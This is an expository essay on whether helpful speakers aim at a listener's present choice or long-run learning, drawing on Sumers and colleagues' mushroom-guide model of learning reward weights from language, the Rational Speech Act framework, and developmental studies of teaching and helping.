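# Whether speakers optimise for the immediate task or the listener's long-run learning

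## Background: a guide, a listener and one message

A guide who takes a tourist out to pick mushrooms can help in two ways. The guide can point to a mushroom and say "take that one", or say "green ones are good", which may not help at this patch but will still be true at the next. People who tell an AI system what they want have the same choice. They can name the action to take now, or they can say what they value so that the system can choose well by itself later. Which does a helpful person say, and what should the system infer from it about that person's values?

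Researchers have modelled the speaker in three ways. In some models the speaker helps the listener with the immediate choice, and in others the speaker teaches. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) model a speaker who weighs these two aims by how many choices the listener will later make alone. The mushroom guide is their example, and all three views can be stated precisely in their small artificial world.

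### Nine mushrooms

The world has nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. Each colour and texture has a fixed value, and a mushroom's value is the sum of its colour and texture values.

| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Green (+2)** | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| **Red (0)** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Blue (−2)** | −1 | −2 | −3 |

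The reward for taking mushroom *a* is R(a, w) = w · φ(a), where φ(a) is a list of six ones and zeros showing which features the mushroom has, and w is the list of the six feature values, called the *reward weights*. The guide knows the weights but the tourist does not. In the analogy, the weights stand for what a person values, which an AI system would have to work out.

Each patch shows three different mushrooms out of the nine, so there are 84 possible patches, and the tourist takes one mushroom from each patch visited. A tourist who picks at random earns 0 on average, because the nine values sum to zero, while one who always takes the best mushroom in view earns 1.75 on average, the maximum that Sumers and colleagues report.

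Computer scientists call this kind of problem a *contextual bandit*. A "bandit" (named after slot machines) is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the player has to learn. In the contextual version, the payoffs depend on the options' features, so what the player learns about one option carries over to others. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of bananas: an animal that learns that ripe yellow ones are good and rotten brown ones are bad has also learned something about the next banana.

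A bandit task involves no planning. The mushroom a tourist takes now has no effect on which patch comes next, so there is never a reason to accept a poor mushroom now for a better position later. Bad choices therefore come only from the tourist's beliefs about the values or from a little randomness in choosing, which makes the setting well suited to studying how values pass from one person to another. Leaving out planning is also a simplification, since most of what people ask of AI systems involves sequences of dependent steps, and Sumers and colleagues list this among the limits of their work. They also allow the guide only one message and the tourist no reply, and they assume that both understand the words in the same way.

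The 2021 paper explains why the mushrooms have graded values. Older models of communication often used a game devised by the philosopher David Lewis, in which one action is right and all the others are worth nothing. In a simulation of such a game, a speaker who aimed only to give the listener true beliefs behaved identically to one who aimed only to get the listener to take the right action. When each option has its own value, the two aims can lead the speaker to say different things.

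### Instructions, descriptions and the horizon

A *message* is whatever the guide says to the tourist, and the model allows two kinds. An *instruction* names an action to take, such as "take the spotted red mushroom"; there are nine, one per mushroom. A *description* says what a single feature is worth, such as "green is worth +2". With six features and five permitted values from −2 to +2, there are thirty descriptions. Many are false, such as "spotted is worth +2", which overstates the value of spots. The guide may still say this, as Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) point out in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, an earlier and shorter account of the model.

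The usefulness of a message depends on what the tourist will do on hearing it. The simplest assumption is that the tourist is a *literal listener*, who takes the message at its dictionary meaning and infers nothing from the guide's choice of it. If the message is an instruction, the literal listener takes the named mushroom if the patch has it and otherwise picks at random. If the message is a description, the listener accepts the stated value of that one feature and keeps its starting beliefs about the other five features. It starts out believing that each feature's five possible values are equally likely, so every feature the guide has not mentioned counts as 0 on average.

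In the model, the listener hears a description and then chooses by a *softmax* rule, in which the probability of taking a mushroom is proportional to exp(β × expected reward). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the listener comes closer to always taking the mushroom it thinks best. Sumers and colleagues fix the listener's β at 3.

Suppose a patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). The instruction "take the spotted red mushroom" earns exactly 1. After "spotted is worth +1", the listener expects 1 from the spotted mushroom and 0 from each of the others. Exp(3) is about 20 and exp(0) is 1, so the listener picks the spotted mushroom with probability of about 20/22, or 91%, and the average reward is about 0.77. "Green is worth +2" is true but doesn't help here because nothing in the patch is green, so the listener picks at random and loses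 two thirds of a point on average.

The order reverses when earnings are averaged over all 84 patches the tourist might meet. The spotted red mushroom appears in only 28 of them, and a literal listener given the instruction to pick it has to guess in the other 56. The instruction earns an average of 0.25. Green mushrooms appear in 64 patches, and "green is worth +2", which did worst at the first patch, earns an average of about 1.28, roughly five times as much as the instruction.

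How much this matters to the guide depends on the *horizon*, H, which is the number of choices the speaker expects the listener to make based on one message, including the present choice. With H = 1, the tourist visits only the present patch, with the guide alongside. With H = 4, the tourist will then visit three more patches alone. Guide and tourist can both see the present patch, but neither knows which patches will follow. For an AI system, a short horizon corresponds to close supervision with frequent new messages, and a long one to acting for some time on the last message received. Sumers and colleagues use the horizon in a formula that weighs reward at the present patch against average reward at future ones, and they tested the formula on people who played the guide.

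### Reasoning backwards from a message

A literal listener ignores a good deal of information, because the guide chose this message over dozens of others and the listener learns nothing from that choice. The standard way to model a listener who does learn from it is the Rational Speech Act framework, which the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming the speaker is trying to cooperate.

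To interpret a message, the listener considers why the speaker chose it, but the speaker chose it by considering how the listener would interpret it. The essay *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* describes this as an infinite regress. The framework stops the regress by starting with the literal listener, who does not reason about the speaker, and then adding two layers. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) set out the steps in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*. In the formulas below, u is the message, w is a possible state of the world, P(w) is the probability the listener gave w before receiving the message, and ∝ means "in proportion to".

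**The literal listener** rules out every state in which the message is false and keeps the rest in their old proportions:

L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) · P(w)

The term ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if the message is true in state w and 0 if it is false. Suppose Alice tells Bob "I ate some of the cookies", and Bob considers it equally likely that she ate only some of them or all of them. The literal meaning of "some" fits both states, since Alice could add "in fact, I ate all of them" without contradicting herself. *Regularized Conventions* (2023) illustrates this with a near-identical example. If Bob interprets the message literally, he therefore still considers the two states equally likely.

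**The speaker** chooses among messages by their usefulness U, with some noise, according to the same softmax rule as before:

S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w))

In the standard version, a message is more useful the more probability the literal listener gives to the true state after hearing it: U(u, w) = ln L₀(w | u). Scontras and colleagues also subtract a cost, which makes the speaker prefer economical messages. The example here leaves out the cost and sets β to 1. If Alice ate everything, "all" would make a literal Bob certain of it, while "some" would lead him to give it a probability of one half, so she says "all" two times in three and "some" otherwise. If she left a few, only "some" is true, so she always says it.

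**The pragmatic listener** runs the speaker's rule in reverse, and asks in which state of the world this speaker would most probably have chosen this message:

L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

When Bob hears "some", he reasons that Alice would certainly have said it if there were cookies left, and would have said it a third of the time if she had eaten them all. He concludes with probability 3/4 that there are cookies left. If he assumes Alice is a more careful speaker, with β = 3, the probability rises to 9/10. The strength of the inference therefore depends on an assumption about Alice that Bob can't check from her sentence. It also depends on what he believed beforehand. If he has never known Alice to leave a cookie, he may reasonably still think that she ate them all.

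*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) disputes whether a literal listener has any useful place in Grice's account. It also objects that the "pragmatic speaker" in these models is really naive, because it expects hearers to attend only to literal meaning. The objection applies to the mushroom guide too, since the guide in the model addresses a literal tourist. A real person who expects an AI system to infer what they leave out might reasonably say less.

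*Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* examined one-shot games in which a listener must guess which object a single word refers to. It found that literal meaning combined with prior expectations predicted the guesses at least as well as the full framework did, so human listeners in such games may reason backwards less than the theory implies. People in the speaker's role, however, did tend to choose the more informative word. This second finding matters more for learning values, because the listener is then a machine, and its designers can make it reason backwards whether or not people do. They still need human speakers to choose their messages in a way the machine can model.

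### From cookies to values

*Value alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to act on what people want. Writing down a complete list of reward weights for a real task is hard, so researchers have looked for ways to learn the weights from people. In one method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, the system watches what someone does and infers what they value, but many different sets of values can explain the same behaviour. A message from a cooperative speaker can be better evidence, because the speaker chose it to help the listener. Speakers can also describe things that are not present, so a guide can warn a tourist about a poisonous mushroom the tourist has not yet come across.

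To apply the framework to values, Sumers and colleagues change two things. The unknown state w becomes the six reward weights, and usefulness becomes the reward that the listener goes on to earn. The 2021 paper justifies the second change with the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. A remark about a passing cloud can be as informative as one about an oncoming car, but only the remark about the car helps the friend. The drawback is that a speaker who cares only about reward may exaggerate whenever that improves the listener's choice, whereas a speaker in the standard version never says anything false if a true message is available.

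A pragmatic tourist can learn much more than a literal one from the same instruction. If the patch holds spotted red, striped red and solid blue mushrooms, and the guide says to take the spotted red one, the pragmatic tourist can infer that spots are probably worth more than stripes. The tourist can then use that at patches where no spotted red mushroom grows.

But the inference depends on what the listener assumes the guide was trying to achieve. Suppose the message at this patch is "spotted is worth +1". A guide thinking only of this patch would say this because spots determine the best choice here, and the listener would learn nothing about green. A guide preparing the listener for a long season would instead describe the feature that matters most across all the patches. A listener who assumed this second goal would infer from the same message that no colour matters much more than spots.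 That is false in this world, where the values of green and blue are twice as large, one positive and the other negative. The listener can't tell from the message and the patch how far ahead the guide was planning.

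## The view that people speak for the choice at hand

The guide can see the present patch but not the later ones, and may not know whether the tourist will visit any. On the simplest view of helpful speech, the speaker therefore ignores later choices and says whatever will get the best result now. In the mushroom model, this speaker behaves as if H = 1.

A command suits this aim well. Sumers and colleagues found that when only the present choice counts, instructions earn the maximum average of 1.75 and descriptions earn less. Commands are also easy to give, since people can often tell which of three things they want without being able to put a value on each of its features. And if the guide stays with the tourist, the guide can give a new command at the next patch in a few words, so the first message doesn't have to be useful for later choices.

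People also tend to judge help by what happens next. In an example that Sumers and colleagues used in 2021, someone who says "it's chilly in here" to get a window closed is satisfied when it closes. In their busy-street example, the friend might hear "Cross after that car passes!" or "Look both ways!". The second would be useful at every later street, but it also has an advantage at this one, because the friend may see a car that the speaker can't. A speaker who is focused on the present choice may therefore still give general advice.

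Some theorists of meaning and some engineers support this view. Benz and van Rooij (2007) tied the relevance of a remark to the decision the listener faces, and Qing and Franke (2015) reported evidence for speakers who aim to influence the listener's action. Their idea could cover a listener with many decisions ahead, but a reference game, in which the listener picks out one object, ends after a single choice. In robotics, Tellex and colleagues (2011) studied commands for moving around and handling objects, and systems of this kind typically learn to map each command directly to an action. When Sumers and colleagues reviewed language input to AI systems in 2022, they wrote that most earlier work had studied instructions, and they cited fourteen works on instructions and six on descriptive language.

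### Why a speaker might exaggerate

A speaker who can't give commands can still aim at the present choice. The second of three simulations that Sumers and colleagues ran in 2021 shows what happens then. They used coloured shapes with the same nine values as the mushrooms, so the mushroom names will do here. The speaker sends a literal listener one of the thirty descriptions. They repeated this for all 84 patches, with three kinds of speaker:

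- The *informer* is the standard speaker of the Rational Speech Act framework, who wants the listener to have true beliefs.
- The *best-action speaker* picks out the best mushroom in the patch, a\*, and scores a message by ln π(a\* | u, s), where π is the probability that the listener takes it after hearing message u at patch s.
- The *reward speaker* scores a message by Σ π(a | u, s) · R(a, w), the listener's average reward at this patch.

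All three speakers choose their messages by the softmax rule. At equal values of β, the reward speaker did better than the best-action speaker on every measure, so Sumers and colleagues set β to 2 for the reward speaker and 3 for the others to bring the two closer. They also calculated the results for speakers with no noise, who always send a message with the highest score.

| Speaker | True messages | Best option taken | Average reward, present patch | Average reward, all patches |
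| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informer | 100% | 50% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Best-action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| Reward | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.522 |
| Best-action, no noise | 46% | 94% | 1.63 | 0.690 |
| Reward, no noise | 49% | 94% | 1.67 | 0.710 |

The informer does badly at the present patch because it ignores what is growing there. All true messages are equally informative to this listener, so the informer picks one of the six at random. Two of them, "red is worth 0" and "solid is worth 0", only repeat what the listener already assumes.

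The other speakers exaggerate because the listener chooses with some randomness. At the patch in the earlier example, the listener chose the best mushroom 91% of the time after hearing the true message "spotted is worth +1". With the false message "spotted is worth +2", this rises to 99.5%, and the average reward rises from 0.77 to 0.99. The exaggerated description works almost like a command. Without noise, the reward speaker earns 1.67 at the present patch, close to the 1.75 that commands would earn.

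Sumers and colleagues attribute the poor results at other patches to the listener's distorted beliefs. They are right overall, but exaggeration alone does less damage than one might expect. Spotted mushrooms are better than others on average, so a listener who overrates spots still tends to choose well. Over all 84 patches, a listener told "spotted is worth +2" earns about 0.64, while one given the true message earns about 0.56.

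The more harmful messages are those that happen to fit one patch. Suppose the tourist is looking at a striped green mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). The listener takes the green mushroom 99.5% of the time after hearing either "green is worth +2" or "striped is worth +2", so a speaker who considers only this patch has no reason to prefer the first message, which is true. But over all patches, a listener told "green is worth +2" earns 1.28 on average, while one told "striped is worth +2" loses about 0.64, because stripes are the worst texture.

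Exaggeration would also do more harm if the listener combined several messages, which the simulation didn't allow. A tourist who had heard that green is worth +2 and, falsely, that spotted is worth +2 would rate a spotted red mushroom as highly as a solid green one, even though the green one is worth twice as much.

Another weakness of the best-action speaker is that it ignores how bad the listener's mistakes are. Sumers and colleagues compare the two present-focused speakers at a patch with a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). The listener takes the best mushroom 74% of the time with the best-action speaker and 63% with the reward speaker. But the reward speaker does more to steer the listener away from the blue one, and the average reward they report is slightly higher, at 0.482 against 0.456. These averages imply that the listener takes the blue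 mushroom about 5% of the time with the reward speaker and 9% with the best-action speaker.

How much the listener loses later depends on the comparison. Both noisy present-focused speakers do slightly worse than the informer across all patches. Without noise they do better, at 0.69 and 0.71 against the informer's 0.539, even though more than half of their messages are false. A feature that matters at one patch often matters at others, so a listener can be better off with a speaker who carefully serves the present choice than with one who states truths at random. Sumers and colleagues still describe the noiseless speakers as generalising poorly, which is true compared with the 1.28 that "green is worth +2" earns.

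People are less willing to say false things than the simulated speakers, who attach no value to truth. In experiments by Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, participants made graded trade-offs between truth and usefulness when the two conflicted. The simulation is therefore better evidence about what focusing on the immediate task would reward than about how often people would exaggerate.

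### Helpers who take over

Developmental psychologists have studied a similar choice in people. Sierksma and Shutts (2025), in *The unintended negative consequences of help in childhood*, distinguish *direct help*, such as giving the correct answer or taking over, from *indirect help*, such as a hint or a question. Direct help solves the problem at hand, while indirect help is meant to leave the learner better able to cope alone. An answer is loosely like an instruction and a hint like a description, though a hint also gives the learner practice, which a description of a mushroom doesn't.

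According to *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting* (2024), parents commonly take over tasks that their children are old enough to do, and this harms the children's motivation. In its first study, 77 American parents of four- and five-year-olds reported taking over less on tasks that they saw as greater opportunities to learn, which were mostly academic. Two further studies, with 140 participants, looked at getting dressed, which parents don't usually think of as a lesson. Parents took over less when it was presented as a chance to learn.

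This supports the present-focused view of what parents do by default when a child needs to get dressed. But if a reminder is enough to change what they do, they must already care about the child's learning, and the default may only reflect what they are thinking about at the time.

A helper may also take over because time is short. *Tripartite interaction among teachers, parents and young children in Chinese parent–child program* describes a boy flattening paper clay to make a pizza. His mother offered to help, but he refused and she let him carry on. The teacher then told him that he needed his mother's help because the pizza was too small to eat, and the mother reached in again while he watched in silence. The teacher later explained that without parents' help there wouldn't be enough time for the rest of the activity. A single case can't show how common this is, but it does show that a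 helper can have a practical reason to put the immediate result first.

Taking over can even result from careful planning. In *When Bayesians take over*, Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model the parent's decision as a planning problem in which the parent can't observe everything that matters. If parents do reason this way, taking over doesn't show that a parent ignored the future.

The evidence from children is less favourable to the view. In *Children perpetuate competence-based inequality when they help peers*, Sierksma (2023) first showed videos of groups receiving either hints or answers to 253 children aged six to nine. The children tended to think the groups who got hints would learn more. Sierksma then told 80 children aged seven to nine about two children their age whom they didn't know, and let them overhear that one was good at puzzles and the other wasn't. When either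 of these supposed peers asked for help in a puzzle quiz, the participant could give a hint or the correct answer.

The children gave hints, the kind of help that teaches, 68.4% of the time. They gave fewer hints to the peer who was bad at puzzles. The coefficients of Sierksma's model imply about 61% hints for that peer and 76% for the other. The children seem to have chosen immediate help more often for the peer who had more to learn. Sierksma suggests that they may have felt sorry for the weaker peer and wanted to make the quiz easier, but the study didn't test this.

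The children in the puzzle study also knew what they were giving up, as 91% said that a person would learn more from a hint, while 72% thought that an answer would make the person happier. Children who expected hints to please gave more of them, but their beliefs about learning didn't predict what they gave. Almost all the children held the same belief about learning, so that belief could hardly explain the differences between them. This makes the result weaker evidence that pleasing the other child mattered more than teaching, as a defender of the present-focused view might claim.

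Sierksma repeated the experiment with 41 children and a maths quiz, and stressed that the first round was practice for the second. The children again gave hints most of the time (62%), with an estimated 53% for the weaker peer and 73% for the stronger one. The link between expected happiness and hints was no longer statistically significant. Hints were no more common than in the puzzle study despite the emphasis on a later round, though the tasks differed and the second study was small. In both studies, the children had to choose between two fixed kinds of help and helped both peers in the same session, which may have made the contrast between the peers unusually obvious.

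It is also unclear how much answers discourage children compared with hints. In *Here, let me do it for you*, Sierksma and Brummelman (2025) gave children a correct answer, a hint or no help. Across their studies combined, children who got help felt less competent, liked the task less and felt they needed more help than children who got none. These effects were modest and largely the same for answers and hints, although children disliked getting answers more than getting hints. A helper worried only about a child's confidence therefore has little reason to prefer hints, and the main argument for them is that they build skill.

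### When there is only one choice

The main objection to the present-focused view is that researchers modelled or observed these speakers and helpers as they dealt with a single choice or task. Sumers and colleagues designed their present-focused speakers to ignore later patches, so this neglect can't count as evidence about people. When the same speakers considered all nine mushrooms at once in the third simulation, they told the truth more often. The parents and children in the other studies did have reasons to think about learning, but none of these studies varied how many choices the learner would later face alone.

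A defender of this view can reply that many real requests concern a single choice. Someone who asks a robot to pass a screwdriver usually wants the screwdriver, and has no plans for what the robot should learn from the request. H = 1 then describes the speaker correctly, and a robot that looked for a lesson about which tools the person values in general might find one the person never intended. But this reply defends a narrower claim than the original view. People may well speak for the choice at hand when it is the only one that matters to them, and still speak differently to a listener who will later have to choose without their help.

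## The view that people speak to teach

On the view that people speak to teach, a speaker who knows more than the listener normally tries to leave the listener able to manage without help. For example, a guide who expects a tourist to carry on alone may care more about how the tourist does over the rest of the season than at the present patch.

### Natural pedagogy and generic sentences

The developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely propose the boldest version of this view in *Natural pedagogy* (2009), that human communication is specifically adapted to pass on *generic knowledge*. This is knowledge about a kind of thing and not only about the item in front of the speaker. They have in mind things that are hard to learn by watching. A child who sees an adult leave a mushroom in the ground can't tell whether it is poisonous or just old, but the adult can tell the child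 in a sentence.

According to the theory, infants come prepared for such lessons. They notice signals that someone is addressing them, and they tend to take what follows as general. In *György Gergely on genericity*, Gergely calls this tendency the genericity bias. Some of the evidence comes from a hiding game that Topál and colleagues played with ten-month-olds in 2008. An adult hides a toy several times under one container and then, in full view, under another. Infants typically keep searching under the first. They made this mistake less often when the adult hid the toy without calling their name or looking back and forth between them and the container. Supporters of natural pedagogy can say that the infants took the earlier hidings as a lesson about where the toy belongs. The result suggests that infants expect to be taught, but it is only indirect evidence of how often adults teach.

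Csibra and Gergely (2011), in *Natural pedagogy as evolutionary adaptation*, argue that this system of teaching is probably unique to humans. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has a different account of what communication evolved for. According to Cognition and Culture's *Pedagogy Week*, he thinks people communicate mainly to share information that matters here and now to partners in a joint activity. His account fits instructions like "take that one" better than generalisations like "green ones are good". Gergely accepts that infants learn facts about the present situation from communication as well as general ones, so natural pedagogy doesn't imply that every remark teaches something general.

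People can express general lessons in *generic sentences* such as "green ones are good", which make a claim about a kind and tolerate exceptions. In the mushroom world, "spotted ones are good" would be a reasonable generic even though the spotted blue mushroom is worth −1. Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman study how people interpret such sentences in *The language of generalization* (2019). Sumers and colleagues cite them when arguing that descriptions are particularly powerful if learners can expect an expert to pick out what is relevant. But the descriptions in the mushroom model are more exact than ordinary generics. "Green is worth +2" gives a number, while a tourist who hears "green ones are good" has to guess how good they are and how often the rule fails.

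### Choosing evidence that rules out mistakes

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turned the idea of a helpful teacher into a formula. The teacher knows the true hypothesis, h, and chooses a piece of evidence, d, to show the learner. The more a piece of evidence would raise the learner's belief in the truth, the more likely the teacher is to choose it:

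P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The exponent α works like β in the softmax rule, so at α = 0 the teacher picks any true example at random. Like the pragmatic listener, the learner knows how the teacher chooses and reasons backwards from the choice:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

Each formula depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks true examples at random and apply the formulas in turn until the answers stop changing.

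Suppose a guide can teach only by pointing to one good mushroom, and the tourist thinks it equally likely that only green mushrooms are good or that both green and red ones are. If both are good, a guide who chose at random would point to a green one half the time, so a tourist who was shown a green one would give "only green" a probability of 2/3. Pointing to a red one would prove that both are good, so with α = 1 a guide who wants to teach "both" points to red three times in four. A tourist who expects this and is shown a green mushroom gives "only green" a probability of 4/5. With more rounds of this reasoning, that probability approaches 1. In the limit, the guide always points to a red mushroom if red ones are good, and a tourist who is shown a green one concludes that red ones aren't.

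Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which 18 students saw a rectangle on a board and marked two points to help a learner work out where it was. The computer labelled each point as inside or outside. Any point would give the learner true information, but two opposite corners rule out far more wrong rectangles than two points near the middle. After a correction for area, 87% of the points inside the rectangle were in the corners, and 97% of those outside were in the band closest to its edge. Other students played the learner. Those who believed a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with the points near the corners, while those who had picked the points themselves did not.

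Adults also choose examples carefully when the lesson is meant for reuse. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 adults to teach an apprentice which three short bead patterns a village liked, using a single ten-bead necklace that contained all three. If 0 and 1 stand for the two colours of bead and the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, then 0000000111 and 0001100011 are both valid necklaces. But the first is also consistent with 13 wrong sets of patterns, and the second with 46.

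The teachers tended to make simpler necklaces than they would have by choosing at random among the valid ones, and the teaching model predicted their choices better than a random model did. Another 295 adults then tried to work out the patterns and make new necklaces from them. They recovered only about a third of the patterns from the human teachers' necklaces, but even fewer from the model's. The human teachers often set out the patterns one after another from left to right, though nothing in the standard teaching model favours that arrangement. People may therefore know something about how others read examples that the model leaves out.

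### Showing and doing

People can also teach through how they carry out a task. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) applied the teaching model to people moving around a *gridworld*, a board of coloured tiles on a screen. They recruited 60 people for the main experiment but lost two people's data. White tiles were worth nothing, and a yellow goal tile was worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible sets of rewards.

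Everyone first practised finding out which colours were safe and using that knowledge on a new board. Ho and colleagues then told them the safe colours and divided them into two groups. People in the *Do* group earned points only for their own moves. People in the *Show* group earned these points too, but they knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different board. They expected a bonus based on that person's points.

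The different board is essential to the design. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Communication in Action* that a learner who faced the same board could copy the moves, so the best way to teach would be to do the task well. On a new board, the learner needs to know which colours are safe.

The Do group took efficient routes to the goal. The Show group went through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles even when safe white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met.

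| Average per participant | Do | Show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Share of later visits on coloured tiles, after reaching the first | 82% | 87% |
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Looping is useful to a learner, even though it seems pointless for reaching the goal. Suppose a person is four times as likely to step on an orange tile when orange is safe as when it is dangerous. If the learner initially considers the two equally likely, one such step makes the odds 4 to 1 that orange is safe, and a second makes them 16 to 1. The difference in looping is also the most striking of the three in the table, though a few participants made very long demonstrations and may account for much of the average.

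The extra moves helped learners. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the person is just doing the task, recovered the rewards more accurately from the Show group's moves than from the Do group's. In the 2020 paper, Ho and colleagues gave the same demonstrations to human observers, whose odds of judging a colour correctly were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstration came from the Show group. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised their odds by a factor of only 1.14, so most of the benefit came from what the demonstrators did. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, used these data to ask whether a robot should assume that people are teaching.

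In this experiment, players lost no points for stepping on safe tiles or taking extra steps, so a detour to teach took only time, and the two groups won about the same number of points. A mushroom guide often faces a harder choice, because the most useful lesson for later may not help the tourist now. In a further experiment in the 2020 paper, players lost one point for each step and ten for each dangerous tile, and some green tiles would sometimes carry them over the danger. Ho and colleagues report that only their full model of a demonstrator who plans around the observer's inferences predicted how people showed what the green tiles did. This suggests that people will accept some loss to teach.

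### Deciding what is worth teaching

The rational teaching model describes how to convey a given lesson, but a guide also has to choose the lesson. In the Rational Speech Act framework, the standard speaker's measure of a message's usefulness is ln L₀. Since exp(β · ln L₀) = L₀^β, this speaker follows the teacher's rule with β in place of α. The "informer" in the simulations by Sumers and colleagues is therefore a teacher in this sense, and it did badly because its rule did not favour the true messages that would earn the tourist most.

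Children seem to do better than this. *Young children have intuitions of great teachers, Stanford researchers find* (Stanford News, 2019) describes an experiment in which Sophie Bridgers, Julian Jara-Ettinger and Hyowon Gweon let children aged five to seven explore two toys and then choose one to teach to someone else. The toys differed in how much fun they were, how hard they were to work out, or both. Coloured lights were generally more interesting than music, and more buttons made a toy harder. The children preferred to teach toys that were more fun and toys that were harder to work out alone. Across six conditions, their choices fitted a model that weighs what the learner would gain from a toy against the difficulty of working it out.

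Two of the older children did the opposite and left the harder toy for the learner to explore. They said they wanted the learner to have the chance to solve a challenging problem. In the model, difficulty lowers the value of exploring a toy, but these children saw it as part of the fun.

The same reasoning would apply to a mushroom guide. A tourist will soon discover without help that a mushroom tastes bland, so a warning about a poisonous one is more valuable. The mushroom model leaves this out because its tourist never learns from experience, but Sumers and colleagues suggest adding such learning.

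### Teaching on request

The main objection to this evidence is that the researchers asked the participants to teach or gave them a reason to. Shafto and colleagues told their teachers to help the learner. Ham and colleagues offered theirs a bonus of up to a dollar that depended on how well the learners did. *Children consider others’ expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach* describes an experiment in which children had to choose one of two toys to teach, although the paper begins from the observation that people help and inform others "even in the absence of a specific request". These studies show that people can teach well, but they don't show whether people do so by default.

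In the gridworld study, the Show group knew that a partner would watch them. They also read an instruction to "show your partner" which colours were safe, and they expected to gain from the partner's success. Any of these could have changed their behaviour. A group that knew about the partner but had no instruction to teach and no share in the points would have helped to separate these effects.

An experiment with younger children strengthens the objection. In *To give a fish or to teach how to fish?*, Gweon, Chu and Schulz (2014) gave 48 children aged four to six a toy with two blocks, two mats and two lights. The choice of block determined which light came on, and the choice of mat made no difference. To show this, a child had to go around or over a table to reach the far mat. When a puppet wanted to learn how the toy worked, 13 of 24 children gave it enough evidence to find out. When the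 puppet only wanted to see the lights, 4 of 24 did. Most children in the second group showed the puppet the lights without also teaching it how the toy worked.

Defenders of the teaching view can cite examples of unpaid help. Gweon and colleagues describe a finding that 12-month-olds point to an object more often for an adult who doesn't know where it is than for one who does. Written instructions or a bonus can hardly explain this behaviour in infants. The finding supports Tomasello's account at least as well as natural pedagogy, though, because the location of one object is a fact about the present situation. Sierksma's puzzle study is better evidence, because the children mostly gave hints when they could have given the answer.

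The best reply is that the situations that matter often include a request to teach. Someone who demonstrates a task to a robot usually knows that the robot is supposed to learn from it, and so resembles the Show group more than the Do group. The request also doesn't explain everything that people did in the experiments. Nobody told the Show group to loop over safe tiles, or the students to mark the corners of a rectangle. They had to work out for themselves what a learner would need. If this reply is right, teaching depends on what the speaker thinks the listener will have to do later. The mushroom-guide experiment tested that possibility by varying how many patches the tourist would visit alone.

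## The view that the horizon decides

In the 2022 model by Sumers and colleagues, the speaker has one aim, which is for the listener to choose well over the whole horizon, H. The balance between teaching and getting the present choice right depends only on H and on how much reward each message would bring. A guide with this aim might tell a tourist on a short visit what to pick, but teach one who is staying for the season how to choose.

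### Adding up the patches

For the present patch, s, the guide scores a message u as the reward speaker in the 2021 simulations did, by the listener's average earnings there, Σ π(a | u, s) · R(a, w). This is the *present reward*, U_present(u | s, w). For later patches, the guide doesn't know what the tourist will find, but the model assumes that the guide knows how likely each patch is, P(s). The *future reward* is the average of the same score over all the patches the tourist might meet:

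U_future(u | w) = Σ U_present(u | s, w) · P(s), adding over all 84 patches

A tourist who visits H patches earns the present reward once and can expect the future reward H − 1 times. The expected total is therefore U_present + (H − 1) · U_future, and dividing by H gives the average per patch:

U(u | w, s, H) = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

At H = 2 the present patch has half the weight, at H = 4 a quarter and at H = 10 a tenth.

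The sum is this simple because one choice doesn't affect the next, and every later patch is drawn from the same 84 with the same probabilities. All later patches therefore have the same expected reward, so the guide can calculate it once and multiply by the number of later patches. If the tourist learned along the way, they would tend to do better on the fifth patch than on the second, and the guide would have to calculate the expected reward for each patch separately.

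This also means the guide doesn't need to know H exactly. Each extra patch adds the same amount to the expected total, so the average number of patches is enough. If a tourist is equally likely to go home after this patch or to visit six more, the average is four, and the guide should say what would be best for a tourist who will certainly visit four in total. When later choices might not happen, the guide should therefore give them less weight but not ignore them.

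When H = 1, the future term disappears and the speaker serves only the choice at hand. As H grows, the present term shrinks towards zero, and in the limit the speaker cares only about later patches. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) studies a speaker of this kind, an artificial teacher that knows what the features are worth but chooses a message without seeing the options the student will face.

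Even a guide with a very long horizon differs from the teacher in the model by Shafto and colleagues, because that teacher wants the learner to believe the truth whether or not doing so brings a reward. The formula therefore covers only the version of the teaching view in which the teacher chooses the lesson for the reward it brings.

### One patch at four horizons

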